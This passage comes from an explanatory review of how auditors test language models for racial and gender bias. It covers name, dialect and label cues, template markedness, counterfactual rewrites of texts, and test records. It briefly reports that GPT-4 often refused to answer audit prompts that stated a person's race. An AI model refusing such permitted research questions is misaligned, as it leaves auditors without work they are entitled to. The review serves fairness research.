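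The names that signal race most clearly also tend to signal lower class, so an auditor who keeps only the best-recognised names will mostly keep names from less educated families. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models using the 40 first names that Gaddis's respondents had identified most reliably. The models gave the least favourable advice about people with Black women's names, which may partly reflect the class those names suggest.

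### What models read from a name

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of fairness tests for hiring, lending and medical triage. In that study, four models and ten volunteers all identified the intended race for each of the same 30 full names, such as Jamal Washington and Emily Walsh.

Their ratings differed much more on class. The volunteers rated Black names as lower-status in 56% of cases. One model did so for 93% of the Black names, and another, Qwen, for none. No model or volunteer rated a White name as lower-status. On a familiarity scale from 1 to 5, the volunteers gave Black names an average of 3.01 and White names 3.95. Two models rated Black names lower, at 2.37 and 2.87, while the other two put every group near the middle. The volunteers also assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad in 95% of ratings, so a test with those names mixes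 ethnicity with national origin.

Morla and colleagues conclude that their results measure a response to everything a name conveys. In the hiring tests where they detected a consistent difference between groups, White men's names scored lowest, the opposite of what human audits usually find. The volunteers also rated White men's names slightly harder to pronounce. When the researchers removed every applicant with the surname Schroeder, which was part of the hardest name to pronounce, White men still scored lowest in three of the four cases, and the gap grew in two. Pronunciation therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores, though removing one surname is a limited check.

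A name's familiarity may affect a model independently of race. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence, such as one about filling out a tax return. All five leaned towards the more popular name, even after the researchers controlled for race, gender and the age that a name suggests. The paper ranks popularity above race as a source of bias, but its fitted coefficients support that ranking in only three of the five models. Choosing a name for a sentence is also very different from judging an application. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to match names on popularity where they can.

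Rare names can also make answers less stable without pushing them in one direction. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller than current systems, on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The questions included the 200 most common and 200 rarest names from US records. After training on the task, the models were about equally accurate with both sets, but their answers varied slightly more among rare names than among common ones. If current models behave similarly, swapping a common White name for a rare Black one could raise the flip rate even if the model favours neither group.

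### Four cues on the same questions

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four kinds of cue using 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked whether some symptoms called for a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.2.

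The name cue was a first name from one of three published lists, inserted into a line of stored information about the user. The explicit label went in the same place and described the user as, for example, a Black male. For the dialect cue, a language model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a native speaker checked every component of the translations. The last cue was a real earlier chat by a Black or White American, placed before the question.

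They then calculated how far each cue moved the answer to each question:

d(c, q) = average answer to question q with cue c − average answer to q with no cue.

If two cues have the same effect, they should move the same questions in the same direction, and their shifts should be highly correlated. These are the average correlations for race:

| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
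| Chats from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier chats and other kinds of cue, same race | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different kinds of cue, same race | 0.66 |
| Same cue, Black and White versions | 0.98 |

The last two rows are the most important because they show that answers depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. Black and White names moved the answers almost identically, so the near-perfect agreement between name lists mostly reflects the effect of including any name at all. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because both shifts in each pair are measured from the same no-cue average and so share its random error.

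Bias depends on the small difference that remains between the groups. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users for each cue, task and model. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender, also in eight of the nine. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the race ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. Depending on the cue, an auditor could therefore report that Black users were 4% less likely or 2% more likely to be told that the law was on their side.

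Some of these reversals are tiny. The ratios for salary advice from GPT-5.2 ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018, and an experiment of this size can detect differences too small to matter. A reversal shows that the direction of the difference depends on the cue, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has two serious and opposite biases.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how often an auditor using a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues. They classed each result as favouring one group, favouring the other, or showing parity. Results disagreed with the majority for the same task and model in 23 of 71 cases (32.4%) for race and 14 of 62 (22.6%) for gender. They describe this as getting the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases, which is a little too strong because a finding of parity also counts as disagreement when most cues show a gap.

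The majority isn't necessarily right, either. Three of the seven or eight cues in each race comparison were name lists, which behaved almost identically, so names counted three times. This may partly explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations and earlier chats in five. The 32.4% is better read as a measure of how much cues disagree than as an error rate for audits.

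### Why the cues disagree

One possible reason is that some cues barely signal the user's race to the model. Tonneau and colleagues gave each model the experiment's prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. They also measured reading level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text.

| Cue | Black-cued prompts read as Black: Llama / OLMo-2 / GPT-5.2 | Change in reading grade | What else comes with it |
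|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% / 65.1% / 99.3% | +1.6 | A statement that users rarely make |
| Dialect | 14.5% / 0% / 9.7% | −0.7 | Grammar, formality, region |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% / 0% / 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 | Class, familiarity, age |
| Earlier chat | 0.1–1.7% / 0% / 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 | Topic, length, tone |

The figures for names are surprising given the perfect recognition in Morla and colleagues' test. Nine of the ten Black first names in that test also appear on one of the lists used here, yet with that list no model identified more than 9% of the users as Black. The two tests used different models and also presented the names differently. Morla and colleagues' test showed only a full name, often with a surname such as Washington, while the test here put a first name before a question about tremors or overtime pay. An auditor who checks names in isolation may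 therefore badly overestimate how much they convey in the real prompt.

This also limits what we can conclude from a null result. If GPT-5.2 infers that 9% of the users are Black and answers both groups alike, the test shows that these names make little difference, but not how the model treats users when it infers that they are Black.

The researchers used regressions to separate the possible influences. For each model and task, they fitted an equation of roughly this form:

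answer = α(question) + β₁(inferred race) + β₂(cued race) + β₃(reading grade) + error.

The first term gives every question its own baseline, so the equation compares versions of the same question. Inferred race is the model's guess, and cued race is what the researchers intended to signal. Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine combinations. Inferred race was significant in seven, and in each of those its effect was larger than that of cued race. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, inferring that the user was Black was associated with an extra $1,239, while cued race accounted for $238. Each additional reading grade was associated with $254 less. An earlier chat that raised the text by five grades would be associated with about $1,300 less, which is about as large as the effect of inferred race.

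These coefficients show associations, because the researchers did not assign the model's guess or the reading grade at random. Reading grade varies mostly with the kind of cue, so it may stand in for length, politeness or topic. When the researchers added measures of length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the association with inferred race remained in most cases where it had been clear before. The equations still explain only a small part of the variation in answers.

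OLMo-2 never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its dialect gaps were the largest of any model. Its ratios on the three tasks were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92, where the last means that it recommended an 8% lower salary for the AAVE version. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the form of the language can change a model's answer without the model inferring race.

This is plausible, but a model's answer to a question about race is only indirect evidence of what it has inferred. OLMo-2 missed about a third of the users whom the prompt explicitly called Black, so its failure to name a race from dialect is weak evidence that it made no association. Reading grade also explains little of the salary gap. The fitted effect is about $400 per grade, and the dialect lowered the text's reading grade by two thirds of a grade, which accounts for less than $300, while an 8% gap is $4,000 even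 on a $50,000 salary. Some other feature of the dialect must account for most of the gap.

The comparison was also uneven, because the "White" version of the dialect test was the original question in standard English, with no cue. An auditor could add a third version in another non-standard dialect to test whether the model marks down AAVE in particular or any departure from standard English. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that a dialect spoken mainly by White people would have its own associations with region and class.

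### Opposite verdicts on hiring

Signalling race through names or through dialect can produce opposite results on the same hiring question. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models from nine organisations answer yes-or-no questions about people in short texts. When he replaced a White name with a Black one in a biography, the share of "yes" answers on whether the person was hireable rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When he rewrote a self-introduction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), that share fell by 30.5 points. The direction of each change was the same in all 19 models. An employer who tested only names would conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

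Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the bias that auditors check for most often. Auditors can easily spot a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, but a penalty for dialect is harder to trace to race. Some other results fit this explanation. Black names made 18 of the 19 models less likely to call a person self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, which suggests that the models still associate the names with negative traits and that training has offset this only for hiring. He did not compare models before and after such training, so his explanation remains a conjecture.

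The two effects also differ in size partly because a name changes one word in a description of someone, whereas dialect changes the applicant's own writing throughout. The AAVE versions combined features such as dropped verbs, double negatives and "ain't", and the models were 77 points less likely to call their tone professional. Some of the fall in hireability may be a reaction to informal writing in general, which employers could defend for jobs that involve formal correspondence but not for most jobs. Even so, because the two effects have opposite signs, a favourable result with names doesn't rule out bias against people who write in AAVE.

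### Choosing names for a hiring test

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a screening model treats Black and White men differently. Applications carry names, so the auditor can use them to signal race, choosing names that vary in class within each race. Gaddis reports that about 92% of boys named DaQuan and of boys named Jabari have Black mothers, but only 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. Among White names, Jordy comes from less educated families and Jake from more educated ones. The auditor can then add similar names for each of the four combinations of race and class.

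An auditor needs several names per group because each name has its own associations. Salinas and colleagues, for example, had to drop the combination of Denzel and Washington. If the scores for names within a group have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n names has a standard error of about σ/√n, however many times the auditor runs each name. If σ is 2 points, the standard error is 2 points with one name and half a point with sixteen. The auditor can also drop each name in turn and recalculate the gap to check that no single name is responsible for it.

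Next, the auditor gives the model complete applications in separate sessions and asks what race and class it would guess and how common the name seems. These should be the applications the test will use, as the recognition figures above suggest. Adding a surname may help, but the surname then becomes part of the cue and needs the same checks.

If an auditor doesn't check how often the model recognises race from each name, a race effect can look like a class effect. Suppose a model takes five points off any applicant it classifies as Black, and class has no effect on its scores. If it recognised Black names as often as Gaddis's respondents did, names from the least educated families would lose 0.918 × 5 = 4.6 points on average, and names from the most educated would lose 0.595 × 5 = 3.0. The 1.6-point difference would look like a class penalty, but it would come entirely from how often the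 model recognised the names as Black. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing names that the model recognises about equally often.

Now suppose that the names pass these checks and the model gives these average scores, which are invented for illustration:

| | Names suggesting higher class | Names suggesting lower class | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Black names | 78 | 73 | 5 |
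| Race gap | 2 | 4 | |

An auditor who compared only higher-class white names like Jake with lower-class Black names like DaQuan would report a seven-point gap. In the full table, the race gap is two points among higher-class names and four among lower-class names. Lower class also hurts applicants more if their names are Black, so the auditor should report all four averages.

Even with this matching, Jordy may suggest a more comfortable background than DaQuan, because it is lower-class only in comparison with other White names. If the model's guesses about class show such a difference, the auditor could state a neighbourhood or a parent's occupation on every application. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly assigned addresses at random. Better neighbourhoods raised call-back rates but did not help Black applicants more than White ones, which is another reason to doubt that class explained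 their whole result.

To signal gender, an auditor must also decide whether to change the pronouns along with the name. Jeoung and colleagues treat pronouns as a separate route by which a name affects the answer. An auditor can isolate that route by keeping a name that men and women share, such as Pat, and changing only the pronouns. *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (Gautam, 2026) criticises the common assumption that each name corresponds to one race and gender, and each pronoun to one gender. This criticism is another reason to report the effect of the cue.

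Whether to test other cues depends on what the system will read. If applicants write covering letters or answer a chatbot's questions, dialect matters, and removing names won't protect anyone who writes in AAVE. If the system uses earlier conversations, the auditor should test those too. Explicit labels are less realistic, because few applicants state their race, but they show how the model behaves when race is stated. A null result with labels needs careful interpretation. Salinas and colleagues avoided labels because GPT-4 often refused to answer when told someone's race, or gave answers that largely ignored the rest of the prompt. The label "White" is also unusual text in itself (see the next section).

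Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each cue, along with the range, instead of a pooled figure. In Törnberg's results, for example, pooling would average a 3-point advantage for Black names and a 30-point penalty for AAVE into a penalty of about 14 points, which doesn't describe the effect of either cue.

### Is a class effect part of the discrimination?

Part of the seven-point gap in the example comes from social class. Whether the auditor should remove that part depends on how the model produces it.

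A model might infer from a name that an applicant is Black, assume a poor background because Black Americans are poorer on average, and penalize the applicant for it. Most people would call this racial discrimination, just as they would if an employer turned away Black applicants on the assumption that they were poor. The assumed class is a mediator between the inferred race and the model's decision, so removing its effect would understate the discrimination.

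Alternatively, the model may associate the name DaQuan with poverty, as it does Jordy. A White applicant with a lower-class name then faces a similar penalty. The part of the gap due to class is a confound if the auditor is making a claim about race.

Because Black Americans come from more disadvantaged backgrounds on average, Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest counting class as an explanation separate from race only if the chosen Black names suggest a lower background than the Black average, or the chosen White names a higher one than the White average. Across all births in their records, the share of mothers who had finished high school was 13.7 percentage points higher for White girls than for Black girls. For the women's names in the experiment, the difference was 30.7 points, so more than half of it came from the choice of names. For men, the difference was 14.6 points across all births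 and 25.0 for the chosen names.

An auditor could follow this rule by choosing names whose average class matches that of each group as a whole. Even then, a test with distinctive names mainly shows what happens to people who have such names, and most Black Americans don't. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did.

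The choice of signal also depends on the legal claim an auditor wants to support. Salinas and colleagues see name audits as possible evidence of disparate impact, which US law defines as a practice that harms one group more than another without a sound justification. They argue that these audits don't test for disparate treatment because they measure the effect of names and not of race, though some legal scholars disagree. An auditor claiming disparate impact doesn't need to remove the effect of class from the gap, because a penalty on names like DaQuan falls mostly on Black applicants whatever the model associates with those names. It's also hard to see how an employer could justify scoring an applicant's name.

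In the example, an auditor who wants to show that the model treats applicants unequally by race should therefore use the gaps of two and four points, and add back any class penalty that the model applies because it infers that the applicant is Black. If the aim is to show how much applicants with names like DaQuan lose, the auditor should report all seven points.

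## Writing the second version of the text

After choosing a cue, an auditor has to write a second version of the text that contains it. The simplest method uses a word list to replace "he" with "she", or one group's label with another's, and leaves every other word alone. A language model can instead rewrite the whole text, keeping its meaning roughly the same but changing anything that seems to depend on the attribute. Or the auditor can generate both versions from a structural causal model, which holds the person's background factors fixed and recalculates everything the attribute affects. The methods differ in which bundled features change along with the cue.

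### Word lists and templates

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* defines the word-list test formally. Let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from replacing one identity term in text x with another. A classifier f passes if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps shows how far a classifier is from passing.

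The researchers applied this to a toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments in online discussions. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Earlier research had traced errors like this to the training data, where words like "gay" appeared unusually often in comments that people had labelled toxic. Swapping identity terms, from a set of 35, changed the classifier's estimate for non-toxic comments by an average of 14 percentage points. The researchers measured this only on comments of about ten words or fewer, because a swap in a longer comment is more likely to produce nonsense.

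Testers can avoid nonsense by writing templates, which are sentences with a gap for the group's name. A few hundred templates produce thousands of test sentences, and the words around the gap stay the same for every group. But the same template can be ordinary with one group's name and strange with another's.

### An unexpected bias against "White"

Writers tend to state a characteristic only when they expect readers to assume something different, a pattern linguists call markedness. American writers often write "female CEO" for a woman but just "CEO" for a man, and they mention race more often for people who aren't White. A template states the race of every group, so it pairs familiar phrases like "Black president" with unfamiliar ones like "White president".

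In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) suggest that this difference can distort a test's result. They filled three sets of templates with labels for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

| Template set | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Positive, neutral and negative remarks, many about race and culture | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." |
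| NS-Prompts | Definitions of occupations from Wikipedia, all neutral, with a race added | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." |
| Regard | Short statements about a person, which human raters had labelled | "___ was a pimp." |

The researchers took models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and trained each of them further to classify sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They then counted the errors for each group. The negative false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model misreads as negative. The gap for group g is

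gap(g) = FPR(g) − average FPR across the six groups.

For example, if a model misreads 12% of the sentences about White people as negative and the average for all groups is 8%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The researchers calculated a similar gap for sentences misread as positive. A group does badly if its negative gap is above zero and its positive gap is below zero.

By this measure, the models treated the label White unfavourably. With the Amazon templates, most models misread sentences labelled White as negative significantly more often than average, and every model misread them as positive less often than average. With the occupation definitions, every model again misread them as positive less often than average, but only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models misread them as negative more often. The Regard results were similar but weaker. The pattern also appeared, with more noise, when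 the researchers skipped the extra training and asked six models for the sentiment of each Amazon sentence, so the extra training probably didn't cause it.

Kohankhaki and colleagues think the apparent bias against White people in these results more likely arises because sentences labelled White are unlike most of the text the models learned from, which makes errors more common. They present this as a hypothesis, supported by similar irregularities they found for groups that writers leave unmarked in gender and sexuality. They also note that the pattern did not appear in two studies that identified groups from records, self-identification or classifiers instead of inserting labels. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), points to signs of the same pattern in older research. GPT-3's text generally had lower sentiment when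 the prompt mentioned White people than when it mentioned other races. Gopher, a large model from 2021, classified text about Black, White and Muslim people as toxic more often than text about other groups.

Markedness doesn't fully explain these results. Sentences labelled African American often showed the same pattern as those labelled White, even though writers often state the label African American. Another possible explanation is that labels for both groups appear frequently in text about racism and conflict, so the models have learned to associate the labels themselves with negative sentiment. This would also be a spurious regularity, but it would come from the contexts in which the labels appear, not from their rarity.

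The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to train a model from scratch on text that states White people's race as consistently as everyone else's, and repeat the experiment. If markedness is the cause, the gap for White should shrink or disappear. Kohankhaki and colleagues leave this to future work because preparing the text and training the model would be very expensive. A cheaper test is to compare "a CEO" with "a White CEO". If adding "White" makes a model more likely to read the sentence as negative, the label itself has an effect. An auditor could then try an equally rare label that is unrelated to race, such as "a left-handed CEO". If that has the same effect, rarity is probably the cause. If it doesn't, the negative associations of "White" are the better explanation.

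It is also unclear how much of this applies to current models. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less affected, because the largest difference in negative FPR between any two groups was 2 points for Llama-3 8B, compared with 21 for Llama-2 13B. But Mistral 7B, another newer model, was in the worse half for positive FPR. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

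The main danger for auditors is that a label test can miss a real bias as well as report a false one. Suppose a model misreads 5% of sentences with no racial label, 12% of those labelled Black and 12% of those labelled White. Swapping the two labels would show no difference. But writers often mention that someone is Black and rarely mention that someone is White, so in ordinary text the model would misread sentences about Black people more than twice as often as sentences about White people. Yang and colleagues observe that well-known sets of paired prompts, such as CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, rest on the unstated assumption that any difference between two versions is due to the attribute being tested. Adding an unlabelled version takes little work and would expose this problem, but it isn't a perfect substitute for a White version because some unlabelled text is about people of other races.

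### When the two answers should differ

A swap test normally assumes that both versions deserve the same answer, but sometimes they don't. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. The paper calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warns that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

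The researchers excluded most asymmetric pairs by focusing on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. When a comment is toxic because it invokes a stereotype about one group, replacing the group usually makes it harmless, so the scores should differ. Most replacements in a harmless comment leave it harmless. The average score gap in their data was 24 points for toxic comments and 14 for non-toxic ones. Part of the larger gap is presumably due to the classifier correctly scoring toxic comments and their harmless replacements differently.

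This rule has exceptions. A harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when a swap turns it into "white power". The researchers also note that in other tasks, such as judging sentiment, asymmetric pairs may not divide as clearly by label.

Medicine has many asymmetric pairs, in which the two versions should get different answers. If a 28-year-old woman has sudden pain in her lower abdomen, a doctor should usually consider an ectopic pregnancy and order a pregnancy test. If an auditor changes the patient to a man, the model should change its answer, and a test that counts every change as bias will wrongly penalise it. By contrast, a patient's sex gives little reason to change the answer to a request for pain relief after a broken wrist. Before seeing the results, the auditor needs to decide which pairs should get equal answers, preferably with a clinician's help.

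Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, acknowledge that demographic details can be clinically relevant. They gave six models 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, and put a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each one. The answer differed from the one without a prefix in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. (The rates they report for individual models average 36%, which doesn't fit this total.)

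These changes are weak evidence of demographic bias because many of the prompts made no sense. One introduced a 45-year-old White man and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer to that question, but the contradiction may have caused the change. Because of such problems, the researchers call the experiment a stress test. They also ran the models with a setting that makes answers vary between identical requests, so some of the changes are probably random.

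### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

An auditor who adds a cue without changing the text around it can create a contradiction, as in the patient example. Swapping words from a list often causes the same problem. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", but the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". In a longer text, an attribute may also appear in pronouns, a person's history, and the names of clubs and places of worship.

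Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, made early use of a large language model to write the second version. They took online comments that mentioned a group and asked LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to rewrite them with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA could change a reference consistently throughout a comment. In one case, it replaced a Jewish gun-rights organisation with the National Rifle Association, changing both the initials and the full name.

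The researchers checked the results in two stages. LaMDA produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment, and a program discarded those that were too different from the original in wording or meaning, or that still seemed to mention the group. Human raters then judged four things:

- whether the new text was fluent and consistent
- whether it still referred to the group, even indirectly
- whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original
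- how close it was in meaning, from 0 to 4

A rewrite had to pass the first three checks and score at least 2 on the last. The label check is useful in other studies too, because it removes asymmetric pairs one at a time, which is more precise than excluding every toxic comment.

Even a sensible rewrite can change too much. In one comment about religious dress, LaMDA replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man". The changes fit together, but the two versions differ in gender as well as religion. If a classifier scores them differently, the auditor can't tell whether gender or religion is responsible. Fryer and colleagues accepted loose rewrites like this because they wanted varied examples that might reveal unknown problems. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of religion needs a stricter standard.

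More recent models still change things they should leave alone. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, gave models 2,377 short scenarios and asked them to rewrite each one as it would have gone if an event had been different. A correct rewrite changes the consequences of that event and keeps everything else. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. The models had to rewrite it as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. The bone should still be broken, and the staff should be alarmed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the bone was intact and that the patient had inflamed soft tissue.

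Claude had written a scenario that usually goes with physiotherapy, instead of working out what physiotherapy would have led to in this case. Raghavan and colleagues call this associational generation. In their tests, three leading models from early 2026 produced valid rewrites 54% of the time on average. The most common error was changing facts that the edited event did not affect. Wording each request in three different ways made little difference. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge the answers, but three human experts largely agreed with its judgements. Newer models may do better.

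Unintended changes to the text are especially harmful in a fairness test. A model that rewrites an engineer's biography to be about a woman may also call her "supportive" or give her a less senior role, because its training text often describes women that way. If a hiring model then gives the new version a lower score, part of the gap comes from stereotypes that the rewriting model added, and the auditor would wrongly attribute that part to the hiring model.

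Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether models can write valid counterfactuals about medical cases. They asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong answer correct, then answer the new question. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raised the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In 385 of the failures, the change was plausible but the answer did not change as intended. For example, one model changed a 24-year-old patient with signs of Crohn's disease from a man to a woman, then gave the same answer as before. In another 175 failures the model changed too much of the case, and in 104 it restated the target answer without changing the relevant facts.

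The three-quarters failure rate may not apply to model-written fairness edits. The task was harder than changing a patient's sex, because the researchers chose the target answer mechanically and a small change might not always have been enough to reach it. It also had the opposite goal. The edit to the Crohn's case failed because the answer stayed the same, which is the desired result in a fairness test. Language models also made all of the plausibility judgements, and no clinicians checked them. Still, the results show that a model can answer most medical questions correctly and be poor at editing the cases. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 82% of the questions correctly but produced valid edits only 10% of the time.

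### Generating both versions from a causal model

An auditor who starts with a causal model can know exactly what should change in the second version. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built three sets of texts this way, including a set of job applicants' personal statements. They first wrote equations for how each applicant's characteristics arise. In these equations, gender affects an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. Each equation also includes a random term for the applicant's background factors.

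To produce a statement, a program draws values for all the characteristics. It also picks a persona, which describes the applicant's motivations and skills, and a template, which outlines the structure of a real personal statement. GPT-4o then writes the text. For the second version, the program keeps the random terms, the persona and the template the same, changes the gender, and recalculates the mediators. GPT-4o writes the text again from the new values. This procedure follows the abduction, action and prediction steps of the 2017 definition. The abduction step is easy because the program recorded the background factors when it created the applicant.

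The researchers used these texts to check the simpler method of asking a language model to edit the original statement. They told the model which characteristics to hold fixed and which it could change. They then used the edited versions to estimate which of two changes, such as changing race or changing education, would affect a classifier's prediction more. For the job applicants, these estimates matched the true order 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. A method that searched for the most similar existing statement with the new value of the characteristic matched it 72% of the time.

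This result is surprising because language models had done better than such searches on an earlier set of restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues point out that people wrote the edited reviews in that set. Language models may be good at imitating how a person edits a short text, but they don't reproduce the process that generated a longer one. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the editing model, which presumably had to guess how much each mediator should change.

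Toker and colleagues also measured how much different models' outputs changed when an applicant's race or gender changed. GPT-4o's outputs changed less than the applicant's quality should have changed according to the equations, and the researchers suggest that its developers trained it to be less sensitive to demographic details. But this explanation doesn't fit all of the results, because in another of their datasets, where the task was to predict violence against nurses, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than the other four models were.

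These are reactions to the full effect of race or gender, including any changes in education and experience, so they can't be read as swap-test results. Toker and colleagues also say their equations are not meant to describe the real world.

### One biography edited three ways

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a hiring model would treat this engineer if he were a woman:

*Daniel Price is a civil engineer with nine years of experience. He was treasurer of his fraternity at university. He now leads a team of six. In 2022 he took four weeks of paternity leave. At weekends he coaches football.*

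For the bare swap, a program changes only the first name and the pronouns. For the full rewrite, a language model is asked to make the biography about a woman. The version in the table is invented, but its changes are typical of the errors described above.

For the propagated edit, the auditor has to write some equations. Suppose that the average parental leave is 2 weeks for men and 26 weeks for women, and that each person's leave is the average for their gender plus a personal factor U. Daniel took four weeks, so his U is 2, and as a woman he would have taken 26 + 2 = 28 weeks. Suppose also that time on leave doesn't count as experience. The extra 24 weeks then reduce his nine years of experience to about eight and a half. The auditor assumes that gender doesn't affect team size or weekend activities, so these stay the same.

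| | Original | Bare swap | Full rewrite | Propagated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | Daniel, he | Danielle, she | Danielle, she | Danielle, she |
| Student society | his fraternity | her fraternity | her sorority | her sorority |
| Parental leave | 4 weeks, paternity | 4 weeks, paternity | 6 months, maternity | 28 weeks, maternity |
| Experience | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years | 8½ years |
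| Current role | leads a team of six | leads a team of six | supports a team of six | leads a team of six |
| Weekends | coaches football | coaches football | volunteers at a school | coaches football |

If the hiring model gives the bare swap a lower score, it may be responding to gender or to the odd combination of a woman who was in a fraternity and took paternity leave. The full rewrite reads more naturally, but "supports" is a weaker description than "leads". Keita and colleagues found that such wording can change a salary estimate even when the name and pronouns stay the same. The propagated edit is consistent, and the auditor can justify every change, but it removes half a year of experience, so a model that does not use gender could still give it a lower score.

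An auditor who wants to measure the effect of the cue would do better to start with the bare swap and repair it. The auditor could write "parental leave" in both versions and change "fraternity" to "sorority", while keeping the four weeks and the nine years. Fraternities and sororities may have different associations of their own, so deleting that sentence from both versions may be safer. This makes the biography slightly less realistic, but the comparison isolates the effect of the cue much better. The auditor can then test whether any remaining difference is larger than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase, which the next section covers.

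To measure the full effect, the auditor needs the propagated edit and should repeat it with different equations. For example, many people would say that gender affects promotion, in which case Danielle might lead a smaller team or none. If including this effect in the equations changes the verdict, the auditor should report both results.

A full rewrite is most useful for long, messy texts, where finding every reference to gender by hand would take too long. The auditor can compare the two versions line by line and undo any change that the new gender did not require.

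### Recording what the edit changed

Someone who reads the audit later will need to know which of these edits the auditor used. Parziale and colleagues propose a standard record for each fairness test, which they adapted from an international standard for software testing. For the biography, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt intent | Score a candidate for a senior engineering job from 0 to 100 |
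| Context and history | New session with no earlier messages |
| Prompts | The biographies of Daniel and Danielle |
| Expected fairness level | The scores differ by no more than two points |
| Actual fairness level | A difference of five points |
| Status | Fail |
| Test environment | Model version and settings |

The entry for context and history is easy to overlook, but it matters because earlier messages can also be a cue, as the previous section showed. Setting the expected level in advance also prevents an auditor from choosing a threshold afterward that gives a convenient result.

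However, the record has no entry for what the edit changed, because Parziale and colleagues assume that the two prompts differ only in the protected attribute. All three versions of Danielle would have the same record apart from the text. Parziale and colleagues also assume that the two answers should be alike, which is wrong for asymmetric pairs such as the patients with abdominal pain. An auditor could fix both problems by adding an entry for every fact the edit changed and why, and another for whether the answers should match. For the propagated edit, the first entry would list the sorority, the 28 weeks of leave and the lost half-year of experience, along with the equations that produced them.

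## Comparing the change with ordinary sensitivity to wording

Suppose a hiring model scores Daniel's biography at 80 and the repaired version about Danielle at 75. The five-point gap may have little to do with gender, because language models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and sometimes even when the prompt stays the same. An auditor needs to know how large these ordinary changes are before treating the gap as evidence about gender.

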